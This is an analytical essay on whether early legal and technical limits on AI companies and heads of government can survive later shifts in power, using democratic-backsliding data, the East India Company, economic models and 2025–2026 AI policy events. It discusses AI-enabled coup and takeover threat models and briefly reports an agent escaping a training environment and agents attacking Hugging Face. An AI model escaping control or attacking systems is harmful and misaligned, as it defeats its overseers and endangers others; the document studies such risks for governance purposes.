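For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of collapse could be no more than about one in ten million. It is hard to see how anyone could establish in advance that the risk was that small. But a regime with a 2.3% annual risk of collapse has an even chance of lasting thirty years, and some dictatorships have lasted longer than that without AI, such as that of the Kim family, which has ruled North Korea since 1948. The closing-window argument therefore doesn't require a regime to last millions of years, and someone who finds *AGI and Lock-in* far-fetched can still accept step 3.

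The more serious limitation is that the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* has to be safe from outside enemies. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Forethought's example of a very long-lasting constitution also assumes a world government with no competitors. A president who seized one country would still face other states, and a chief executive who seized a company would still face at least one government. 80,000 Hours similarly says that seizing one institution could be a long way from deciding everything, although it expects people who gain power through AI to use that AI to entrench themselves. While rivals remain, whether a political takeover is irreversible depends on their willingness and ability to intervene, and they often have reasons to trade with a dictator instead.

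### How often countries turn back from autocracy

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses experts' judgements to score countries each year on an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to measure how often countries that become less democratic reverse the decline. It counts a decline as an episode of *autocratisation* if the score falls by at least 0.01 in the first year and at least 0.10 in total. If a recovery of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the decline ending, the whole episode is a *U-turn*. The limit is five years because most countries hold an election in that time.

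Between 1900 and 2022, 98 of 204 completed episodes of autocratisation (48%) were U-turns. Nord (2025) updates this to 102 of 198 (52%) for 1900 to 2023. Since the mid-1990s the rate has been about 70% (32 of 46). In 93% of U-turns, the country roughly regained or exceeded its earlier democracy score.

The recent rate probably makes recovery look easier than it is, because it leaves out countries where democracy is still getting worse. Forty episodes were still going on at the end of 2022, and if none of them turned back, the rate since the mid-1990s would be 37%. Many U-turns also began in countries that were already autocracies. For democracies alone, V-Dem's 2025 policy brief *U-turns* reports 99 episodes since 1900. Democracy broke down in about four-fifths of them, and 46% of the 99 recovered after a breakdown.

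Countries that recovered from democratic decline halted it after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its old level after a decline lasting more than ten years, and V-Dem concludes that reversal becomes nearly impossible after a decade. This seems to be direct evidence of a closing window outside AI, though some of the pattern may come from differences between countries. Declines last longer and recovery is less likely where courts and opposition parties are weak, so that weakness, rather than the passing of time, may be what prevents recovery.

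Recoveries often don't last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back after 1994. Nearly 90% failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. The two that managed it, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies by the sixth year. One reason is that autocrats leave loyal judges and officials behind. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, but people loyal to his predecessor still filled many of the institutions he wanted to reform. New leaders may also enjoy the powers they inherit. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and gave the job to his own predecessor as president.

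Zambia shows that recovery is possible but can be fragile. The opposition unexpectedly won the 2021 election after years of growing repression, and Nord and colleagues open their paper with this success. But *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes Zambia as sliding back into autocracy. It counts 44 countries that are becoming less democratic and ten in the middle of a U-turn.

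V-Dem attributes most recent U-turns to some combination of independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions and mass protest, often with help from abroad. Fair elections and independent election bodies played a part in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Legislatures can do very little once a decline has begun. In rare cases an autocrat makes a mistake, such as calling a referendum after overestimating public support.

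Obedient AI wouldn't abolish courts or elections, but if it had replaced the officials, soldiers and police, a united opposition could win the vote and still not take office. A president with honest AI forecasts might also misjudge public support less often. Help from abroad would survive better, since the president doesn't command the people who provide it, but V-Dem finds that it works only where domestic democratic forces are strong.

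We therefore can't use the past rates to estimate how often countries would recover from an autocrat with obedient AI, because every autocrat in the data needed people's cooperation. The rates are more useful for the years before AI has replaced those people. A president who needed two terms to automate the government would still face an election halfway through, but one who could do it in three years might not. According to the 2026 report, the measure of legislative constraints on the US president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, but the electoral parts of the score stayed stable. Elections, the usual way to recover, were therefore still available.

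### How Parliament regained control of the East India Company

The U-turn figures are about heads of government. For companies, the nearest precedent is probably the English East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the 1810s it had an army of roughly 200,000 men. Its shareholders and former employees sat in Parliament. A letter between London and Calcutta could take six months, so even the directors had trouble controlling their employees.

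Parliament got a chance to regain leverage over the East India Company when the company ran out of money in 1772. The next year, the government lent it £1.4 million and Parliament passed the Regulating Act, which set up a governor-general with a council and a supreme court in Calcutta. The act also required the company's directors to show ministers their correspondence about Indian revenue and government. The law worked badly. The council spent years fighting the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and ministers learned of decisions only long after the company's men had carried them out.

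In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a stronger bill, which would have handed the East India Company's government of India to commissioners named by Parliament. The House of Commons passed it, but the company campaigned against it, and George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it. The next year Parliament passed William Pitt's milder India Act, which created a Board of Control, a group of ministers who could read and rewrite the company's instructions on political and military matters. The act left the directors in charge of trade and most appointments.

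Even this didn't let Parliament control events in India. The 1784 act condemned wars of conquest, yet Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, greatly expanded the company's territory by war. The directors and ministers eventually lost patience with him and he went home, but the company kept the territory.

Parliament weakened the company further when its charter came up for renewal, usually every twenty years. In 1813, under pressure from merchants who wanted to enter the market, it ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except in tea. In 1833 it ended the company's trading business and guaranteed shareholders an annual dividend of 10.5%, paid out of Indian taxes. The company carried on as a government under ministers' supervision. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year, after a brutal war, Parliament transferred the company's territory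 and armed forces to the Crown.

This took 85 years from the first act, though ministers had gained formal authority over the company's political decisions after only eleven. Only Parliament regained control. Indians had no vote under either arrangement and paid for the shareholders' compensation. If a loss of control counts as irreversible once it lasts a generation, this one, from 1773 to 1858, would qualify, but the company had lost most of its independence well before 1858.

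Britain was able to regain leverage over the East India Company for several reasons. The company needed money, and later a renewal of its charter. Its directors lived in London, subject to British courts, and it relied on the Royal Navy and royal regiments for protection. Rival merchants wanted its monopoly ended. And the company never came close to being stronger than the British state at home, however powerful it was in India.

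Obedient AI would leave some of this leverage in place. A company with obedient AI might still need licences, electricity and chips, and its managers would still live where police could arrest them. Rivals would still want its business unless it had pulled far ahead of them. But an AI company growing as quickly as today's leaders might never need a rescue like the East India Company's in 1773, which gave Parliament the chance to regulate it. A government that had to wait for a licence to expire might also find twenty years far too long.

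The armed forces would make the largest difference. In 1858 Parliament could transfer the East India Company's army by passing a law because officers accepted the change of employer. Some of the company's European soldiers protested that nobody had asked them, and thousands took their discharge, but they didn't fight to keep the company in power. An army of AI systems would change sides only if someone could change whose instructions it followed, and a company that built the systems might have made sure nobody else could.

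## Whether early constraints still bind after power has shifted

If a company commanded an army of AI systems, a ten-year-old law would protect the legislature no better than one passed that morning. This is a problem for the closing-window argument because the argument's own second step implies it. Once overseers can't enforce limits on a principal, they can't enforce the old limits either. Acting early would then gain them a few years of compliance, ending about when the limits began to matter.

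Forethought concedes that "a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations". It replies, among other things, that some protections take more than one person to undo and that opportunists might never get their chance. Its replies don't require the overseer to stay strong, but each depends on conditions that may not last.

The objection counts more against the strong conclusion than the weak one. Suppose that after the shift an overseer has a 20% chance of enforcing any limit, old or new. To impose a new limit, it would first have to agree on one while the principal used its AI to prevent agreement. If it has a 30% chance of agreeing, waiting produces a binding limit 6% of the time. If an early attempt to pass the same limit has a 60% chance of succeeding, it produces a limit that still binds after the shift 12% of the time. The early limit does better only because the overseer made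 the decision before the shift, just as South Korea's constitution had given legislators the power to lift martial law before it was declared.

But both figures approach zero as the chance of enforcement does. In the extreme case that the strong conclusion describes, an ordinary early limit is as useless as a late one, so the conclusion depends on constraints that something other than enforcement keeps in place.

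### What could hold a constraint in place

Early constraints could stop the capability gap from opening, so that the overseer never becomes weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Some open models already exceeded the 10^24 limit four- or fivefold in 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

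The treaty would work only while training a leading model takes many chips that governments can find. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from a permitted training run, so the treaty would restrict research too, and Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make their plan less effective. The treaty would also restrain companies much more than heads of government. The American and Chinese governments would be the first members of the council that runs it, and Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian abuse as a tradeoff.

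A milder approach is to slow the use of AI in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small one. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026).

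Suppose a company produces a new model every 90 days. Requiring a 14-day wait before staff can use each new model would slow that cycle by at most 13%, and by less in practice because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the cycle shortened to 14 days, the same wait could halve the company's speed. A fixed wait therefore restrains a company more as research accelerates, which few other limits do. For the rule to last, someone outside the company must be able to check that staff aren't using the new model early, and competitors must wait too.

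Engineers could also build a constraint into the technology. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Until those exist, inspectors would need physical access. Forethought wants companies to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or insert a secret loyalty. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson suggested handing work to AI systems that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. These systems would already be in place when progress became very fast.

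The rule against tampering is especially useful because it protects the other rules. If AI did nearly all of a company's research and refused to remove its own restrictions, a chief executive who wanted an unrestricted model would have to find people willing to build one. The more of the work AI took over, the harder those people would be to find, whereas most other checks on a chief executive would get weaker.

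However, the chief executive might use an older model or an open-weight one to do the work. Researchers routinely retrain models, and Forethought acknowledges that any retraining could produce a model that breaks the rules. A company would therefore need security that holds against its own executives. For example, separate teams could control different stages of development, and storing a digital fingerprint of each model in several places would reveal any later alteration. The restrictions would also have to carry over to every new model. And if the rules turned out to be mistaken, AI that refused to help change them would be harder to correct.

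A constraint may also last because several strong parties would lose from a breach and would punish it together. Forethought wants armies to buy AI from more than one company and legislators from all major parties to know what each company's best models can do. Such a coalition has to match the principal's power only collectively, but each member has to expect the others to act. Suppose any three of five parties could stop a president from ignoring a court, but one or two acting without the others would be ruined. If each expects the others to do nothing, none will act, even if all five want to.

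Clear limits make this less likely. If a rule says that nobody may command more than a tenth of the army's robots, everyone can recognise a breach and knows that the others recognise it too. If the rule only forbids "excessive concentration", people can disagree about whether anyone has broken it. A principal can still defeat a coalition through a series of small breaches, by buying off its members one at a time, or by becoming so powerful that they would lose even if they all acted together.

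Another option is to remove the opportunity for a coup before anyone thinks of using it. An executive who needs several colleagues' permission to use an unrestricted model might never consider a coup, but might if the model were readily available. Forethought thinks that denying people easy access might prevent most attempts. It doesn't estimate how many would-be usurpers are opportunists, and it is hard to see where such figures could come from. Restricting access requires no enforcement against people who never try, but it does nothing to stop a leader who already intends to seize power. The restrictions also have to be kept up to date, because a rule written for the AI of 2026 may miss whatever makes a coup easy in 2030.

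### How a principal can make up for a limit

Instead of breaking a constraint, a principal can obey it and build up its power elsewhere. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model this response in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*. They distinguish formal power, which comes from institutions such as voting rights, from informal power, which comes from a group's wealth, weapons or organisation.

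In their model, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete in every period. The winners choose the economic rules for that period and the political system for the next one. Democracy gives the citizens a fixed advantage, but the elite can spend money on informal power, for instance through lobbying, bribery or paramilitaries. Let *x* be the informal power the elite has bought minus the citizens' formal advantage. The elite keeps spending until

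(extra chance of winning from one more unit of *x*) × (value of winning) = (cost of one more unit).

In the simplest version, neither the value of winning nor the cost of power depends on whether the country is a democracy at the time, so the elite aims for the same *x* either way. If democracy gives citizens ten more units of power, the elite buys ten more units too, which leaves it with less money but the same chance of winning. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result *invariance*.

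Their main example is the American South. After the Civil War, formerly enslaved people gained the vote, but landowners used violence, intimidation and restrictions on workers' movement to keep control. The South kept its plantations and cheap, repressed labour, and remained relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century.

Exact invariance requires strong assumptions. Each unit of informal power has to cost the same however much the elite buys, and informal power has to be as effective in a democracy as elsewhere. If informal power is less effective in a democracy, the elite makes up only part of what it lost. A partial offset is also the more plausible prediction for AI.

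Two further results suggest that AI principals would be good at offsetting limits. The elite wins more often when it is smaller, because its members are less able to leave the spending to one another, and when money buys more informal power. The head of an AI company is close to an elite of one, and obedient AI could make lawsuits, lobbying and surveillance much cheaper. A company might therefore comply fully with a cap on its training runs and put its effort into becoming indispensable to ministries. The legislature would then lose the ability to impose other limits, even as it saw the company obeying the cap.

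Acemoglu and Robinson also consider the case where the political system is harder to change than economic policy. Democracy can then survive for a long time while policy favours the elite more often than it would without democracy. They call this *captured democracy*. An AI regulator could similarly keep its budget and statute while the company decided the rules.

A larger formal advantage for citizens can make elite control more likely, because the elite then has more to lose from democracy and spends more to avoid it. The elite gives up only when the advantage is large enough, and democracy then becomes permanent. A compromise that sets a moderate limit on a company might therefore backfire, by provoking the company to build up influence that the limit is too weak to overcome.

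According to the model, reform is more likely to last if it also makes informal power less effective or reduces what the elite would gain from control. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and led to the abolition of trading monopolies and privileges. (The East India Company kept its monopoly, with some interruption, until 1813.) Together, these changes altered who had wealth and influence as well as legal authority.

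### Two limits that companies set for themselves

In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a for-profit arm and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, by which point it might also have been very hard to control. But in October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company.

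The shift in power was towards investors. OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars for computing power, and some of its backers could reduce their investment by billions if it didn't restructure. OpenAI explained that a cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not once there were many. No regulator had become too weak to enforce the cap, and the nonprofit's board could have defended it but agreed to the change.

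The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over the restructuring because they supervise charities. They let OpenAI drop the cap but secured other powers. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the nonprofit keeps the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission. California can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense, and a San Francisco court has jurisdiction over disputes. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's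 chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The states gave up a promise of future money for rights they could use immediately, a trade that the history of the franchise supports. But the right to notice does not let them block a decision, and most of the nonprofit's directors can still sit on the company's board. The critic Robert Weissman, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board had tried to assert itself in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but had to take him back. The new powers would be more convincing if the safety committee stopped a release that the company wanted.

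Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain levels of ability, and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that the strictest requirements would be very hard for a single company to meet.

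The commitment had exceptions from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the first version let Anthropic loosen its limits in an extreme emergency. The second widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could require an expensive pause. Williams and Freund disliked losing the commitment, but they preferred Anthropic to be candid rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

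Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels, and it reached one less than nine months later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which the company said it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, judging by what it expected of future models. The old policy would have required Anthropic to make a documented case, at a lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy committed the company to pursuing goals it had set for itself.

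Not every change made the policy weaker. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports (Anthropic 2026, version log). In November it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considered this delay very substantial because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

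Anthropic's growing strength relative to the state doesn't explain these revisions, because no outsider could have enforced the pause commitment in 2023 either. The commitment lasted until the company decided the drawbacks of keeping it were too great. But the policy also led eleven other companies to adopt similar frameworks, which became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic can't repeal those laws, although they don't require the pause it once promised.

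### A law and two treaties

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers moved the date to December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and the European Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business. More than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

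The companies didn't need superior AI to gain influence, and the EU could have refused them. The delay left in force the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are more relevant to the concern here. The act exempts military and national-security uses, so it never limited heads of government much.

OpenAI's cap, Anthropic's pause commitment and the EU's postponed duties were all limits that would become burdensome later, and each gave way before it had imposed a large burden on anyone. This is a problem for the closing-window argument, because its supporters often want overseers to agree now on rules for AI that doesn't yet exist. Until such a rule takes effect, few people depend on it, and those who expect it to burden them have time to get it changed.

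The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took effect more quickly. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped many battleships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building new ones for ten years. The treaty also limited their total tonnage, allowing Japan three-fifths as much as the United States or Britain. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

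Japan abandoned the naval limits more because its politics had changed than because it had grown stronger relative to the United States. Naval officers who resented the treaty's ratio had pushed aside colleagues who supported it. A nationalist had shot one prime minister after he backed a further naval treaty, and young naval officers had killed another. Japan had gained on the United States at sea, since it built close to its limits while the Americans left many permitted ships unbuilt. But American industry was much larger, and the treaty had protected Japan from an arms race that it would probably lose.

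The treaty kept affecting the balance of power after it ended because battleships take years to build. Japan began building the *Yamato*, its largest, in November 1937, and it entered service only in December 1941. A constraint can also shift the later balance against a party that wanted it. The treaty had barred the United States from building new fortifications on Guam and in the Philippines, which helped leave them exposed when Japan attacked.

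The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. It has stayed in force through the collapse of the Soviet Union, China's rise as a space power and the growth of private launch companies. This shows that a constraint can outlast large shifts in power, though the treaty's parties have had little reason to break it. A missile on the ground can deliver a nuclear weapon more cheaply and reliably than a satellite can. When the Soviet Union saw an advantage, it developed a weapon that would come down before completing an orbit, and the American government decided that this was not a violation. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon for use in orbit, which Russia denied. Deploying such a weapon would test the treaty far more than anything has so far.

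### The repaired argument

No principal in these five cases ignored a limit because its overseer had become too weak to respond, so we can't use them to estimate how often that would happen with AI. Limits more often failed because the people responsible for them changed their minds or gave in to ordinary pressure. A legislature trying to bind AI companies would have to guard against that too.

The closing-window argument can survive the objection if it makes a narrower claim:

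1. Enforcement gets harder as the capability gap widens, for old limits as well as new ones.
2. A limit that depends on later enforcement therefore gains only modestly from being early.
3. Some constraints keep the gap smaller, or keep the control of force divided, and so make later enforcement easier.
4. Overseers can impose these constraints much more easily before power shifts than afterwards.

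So early action matters most for constraints that change the later balance of power. In the two-period example, an overseer whose later chance of winning was 0.7 instead of 0.2 didn't need a binding limit.

Suppose a legislature can try now for either a cap on training runs or a law that makes a company sell overseers every model it uses internally, and each has a 60% chance of passing. With the earlier figures, if the legislature tries for the cap now, and again later if it fails, it ends up with a binding cap about 14% of the time. If it tries for the sales law now and the cap later, that rises to about 20%. This is because passing the sales law gives the legislature better AI, which raises its later chance of passing a cap from 30% to 50% and its chance of enforcing one from 20% to 60%. The better AI also makes other limits easier to enforce, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

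These figures are invented, and they assume that the sales law lasts. That law is more likely to last than a rule that sits unused until a crisis. An overseer with this quarter's model would soon notice if the company withheld the next one, and would be only a quarter behind when it objected. The law is therefore tested every quarter, while the overseer is still fairly strong. The law would fail if progress became so fast that one quarter gave the company a decisive lead, or if the company kept its best model secret. The company would also fight such a law harder than a cap if it understood how the law would affect its future position.

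The most important constraints on a head of government are those on who commands the AI that replaces soldiers and officials. Forethought proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officers, or need approval from several senior officials with a possible veto for judges, so that no individual controls enough of it to stage a coup. Soldiers today can refuse an unlawful order, and this proposal would preserve that check. If a legislature waited until machines loyal to the president had replaced the soldiers, it could still pass the same rule, but it would need those machines to enforce it.

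## Why powerful actors might accept limits early

Imposing an early limit over a president's objections takes a strong overseer, but contenders for power sometimes agree to limits voluntarily. Before anyone knows who will command the most capable AI, each contender could lose, so each may accept a limit on whoever wins in return for protection from the others. Their willingness to agree depends mainly on how uncertain they are about who will win.

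### Agreeing before anyone has won

In *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1985) explain why people who disagree about a decision may still agree on rules for making it. A rule that applies to everyone and lasts for decades will sometimes help and sometimes hurt each person, and nobody can predict the balance. The philosopher John Rawls had asked people to imagine choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society, whereas Brennan and Buchanan rely on uncertainty that people really have. This uncertainty is smaller when a rule is narrow or temporary. AI companies could easily work out who would lose from a six-month ban on one kind of model, but it would be harder for them to tell who would lose from a permanent rule about whichever company leads.

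The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg applied similar reasoning to courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that expects to stay in government has little use for judges who can overrule it, but a party that may soon be in opposition wants a court where it can challenge the government's abuses of power. Ginsburg therefore treats a strong constitutional court as a form of insurance that politicians set up when they are unsure of winning elections.

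South Korea is one of Ginsburg's main cases. Its politicians negotiated a new constitution with a powerful constitutional court in 1987, shortly before a presidential election that any of three leading candidates might have won. Roh Tae-woo won with less than 37% of the vote, and the other two later became president. In Taiwan, the governing party dominated the reforms, so it had less need of insurance against losing power. The Korean court was still strong enough in April 2025 to remove President Yoon over his declaration of martial law. But power had changed hands several times by then, so each party had reason to keep the court working. An actor that permanently won a contest over AI would have no such reason.

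For AI companies, the best-known proposal of this kind is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. A company would sign a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, it would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. A company that saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a year would give up $209 million on average, and would immediately gain goodwill from the public, its staff and governments.

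The clause is cheap because the profits are unlikely, so its expected cost rises as a company succeeds. Investors who buy shares for the small chance of an enormous return would also object sooner than this average suggests. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar limit, and the company dropped it when it needed those investors. The clause also redistributes money but doesn't limit power, so a company could pay everything it owed and still have AI that no regulator could match.

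### Four rivals and one prize

Suppose four equally strong companies compete for a winner-take-all prize of 100. Each values an amount at its square root, so the first gains matter more to it than later ones. A binding equal split gives each company 25, which it values at 5. If they compete instead, each has a one-in-four chance of winning 100, which it values at 10, for an average of 2.5, so all four prefer the split.

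Now suppose one of them pulls ahead. If it puts its chance of winning at *p*, the contest is worth 10*p* to it, so it refuses the split once *p* exceeds one half. A *risk-neutral* company, which values every unit of the prize equally, compares 100*p* with 25 and refuses once *p* exceeds one quarter. Such a company has no reason to prefer the split even at the start, and it refuses as soon as it believes it has even a slight lead.

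The others could offer the leader more than an equal share. To accept, a company that values amounts at their square roots needs at least 100*p*², and a risk-neutral one needs at least 100*p*.

| Company's estimate of its own chance | Smallest share it accepts (square-root values) | Smallest share it accepts (risk-neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 60% | 36 | 60 |
| 90% | 81 | 90 |

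If the companies agree about one another's chances, some split will always satisfy all of them. But a split that gives the leader 81 hardly limits it. Overconfidence can also make agreement impossible. If each of the four companies puts its own chance at 60%, each needs 36 even with square-root values. Together they need 144, more than the 100 available.

A front-runner has more reason to agree if winning is dangerous. Suppose the winner has a 50% chance of losing everything, either because the government seizes the company or because the AI escapes its control, and a split would remove that danger. A company with square-root values and a chance p of winning then values the contest at 5*p, so it would gain nothing by refusing an equal split even if it were certain to win. A risk-neutral company would refuse only if its chance of winning exceeded one half. Companies are therefore more likely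 to consent if the overseer seems ready to use its powers.

An overseer that has the powers but seems unwilling to use them does not have this effect. A powerful actor may then stop consenting to limits while the overseer could still impose them. For example, one research result might raise a company's chance of beating its rivals from 25% to 60% within a month. The legislature could still close the company's data centres, but it could no longer count on the company to agree to an equal split.

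Several companies could also outgrow the state while remaining evenly matched, leaving them still uncertain which of them would win. They might still want to split the prize, but they would have to enforce the agreement against one another. If the winner can keep the whole prize anyway, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each company, the same as no agreement.

### What the companies offered in the autumn of 2026

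The leading American AI companies were closely matched in the autumn of 2026, and their heads repeatedly asked for limits. On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the other two required agreement from others. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

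On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
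- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord created no new regulatory requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

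The accord is like a split that the winner in the four-rival example can abandon. The companies gave up little by signing it, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a limit they couldn't escape. An outside auditor might still notice something a legislature would miss, but only while the company lets the auditor in.

Amodei's November essay went much further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises its proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training an advanced model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block internal training and use as well as public releases, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would also require embedded evaluators, prevent AI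 from improving itself without human involvement, and moderate the pace of the whole industry.

Besides its 14-day wait and the delay to its next model, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, it had also moved dozens of people from making its models more capable to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. These steps are real sacrifices, but Anthropic can reverse any of them by itself.

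Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, November 30. They proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

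*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI had taken its most expensive step earlier, in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

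None of these proposals had become law by December 2, when VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026) describes a chilly reception for his ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. In the autumn of 2026, therefore, the government was the main party that had not agreed to limits. It had shown in June that it could coerce AI companies, and two of the leading companies were asking it for common limits.

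The limits on offer were also aimed mainly at AI that escapes control or helps people build weapons. Some of them would also help against a different danger, a chief executive who misuses obedient AI. Embedded evaluators could fill in for some of the insiders who might otherwise have reported an abuse, and a government that can block internal training can stop a company from getting too far ahead. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact under which humans always control AI, but AI that obeyed one chief executive perfectly would satisfy that principle.

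### Fear, rivalry or capture

Amodei and Altman may be asking for limits because they are afraid. In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Such fear could lead a front-runner to accept limits, because it makes winning less attractive.

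Powerful actors may also accept limits in order to bind their rivals. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. OpenAI likewise argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. A company could have this motive with or without real fear. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Anthropic is winning the race and wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does. Such a law would require little change from Anthropic and more from its rivals.

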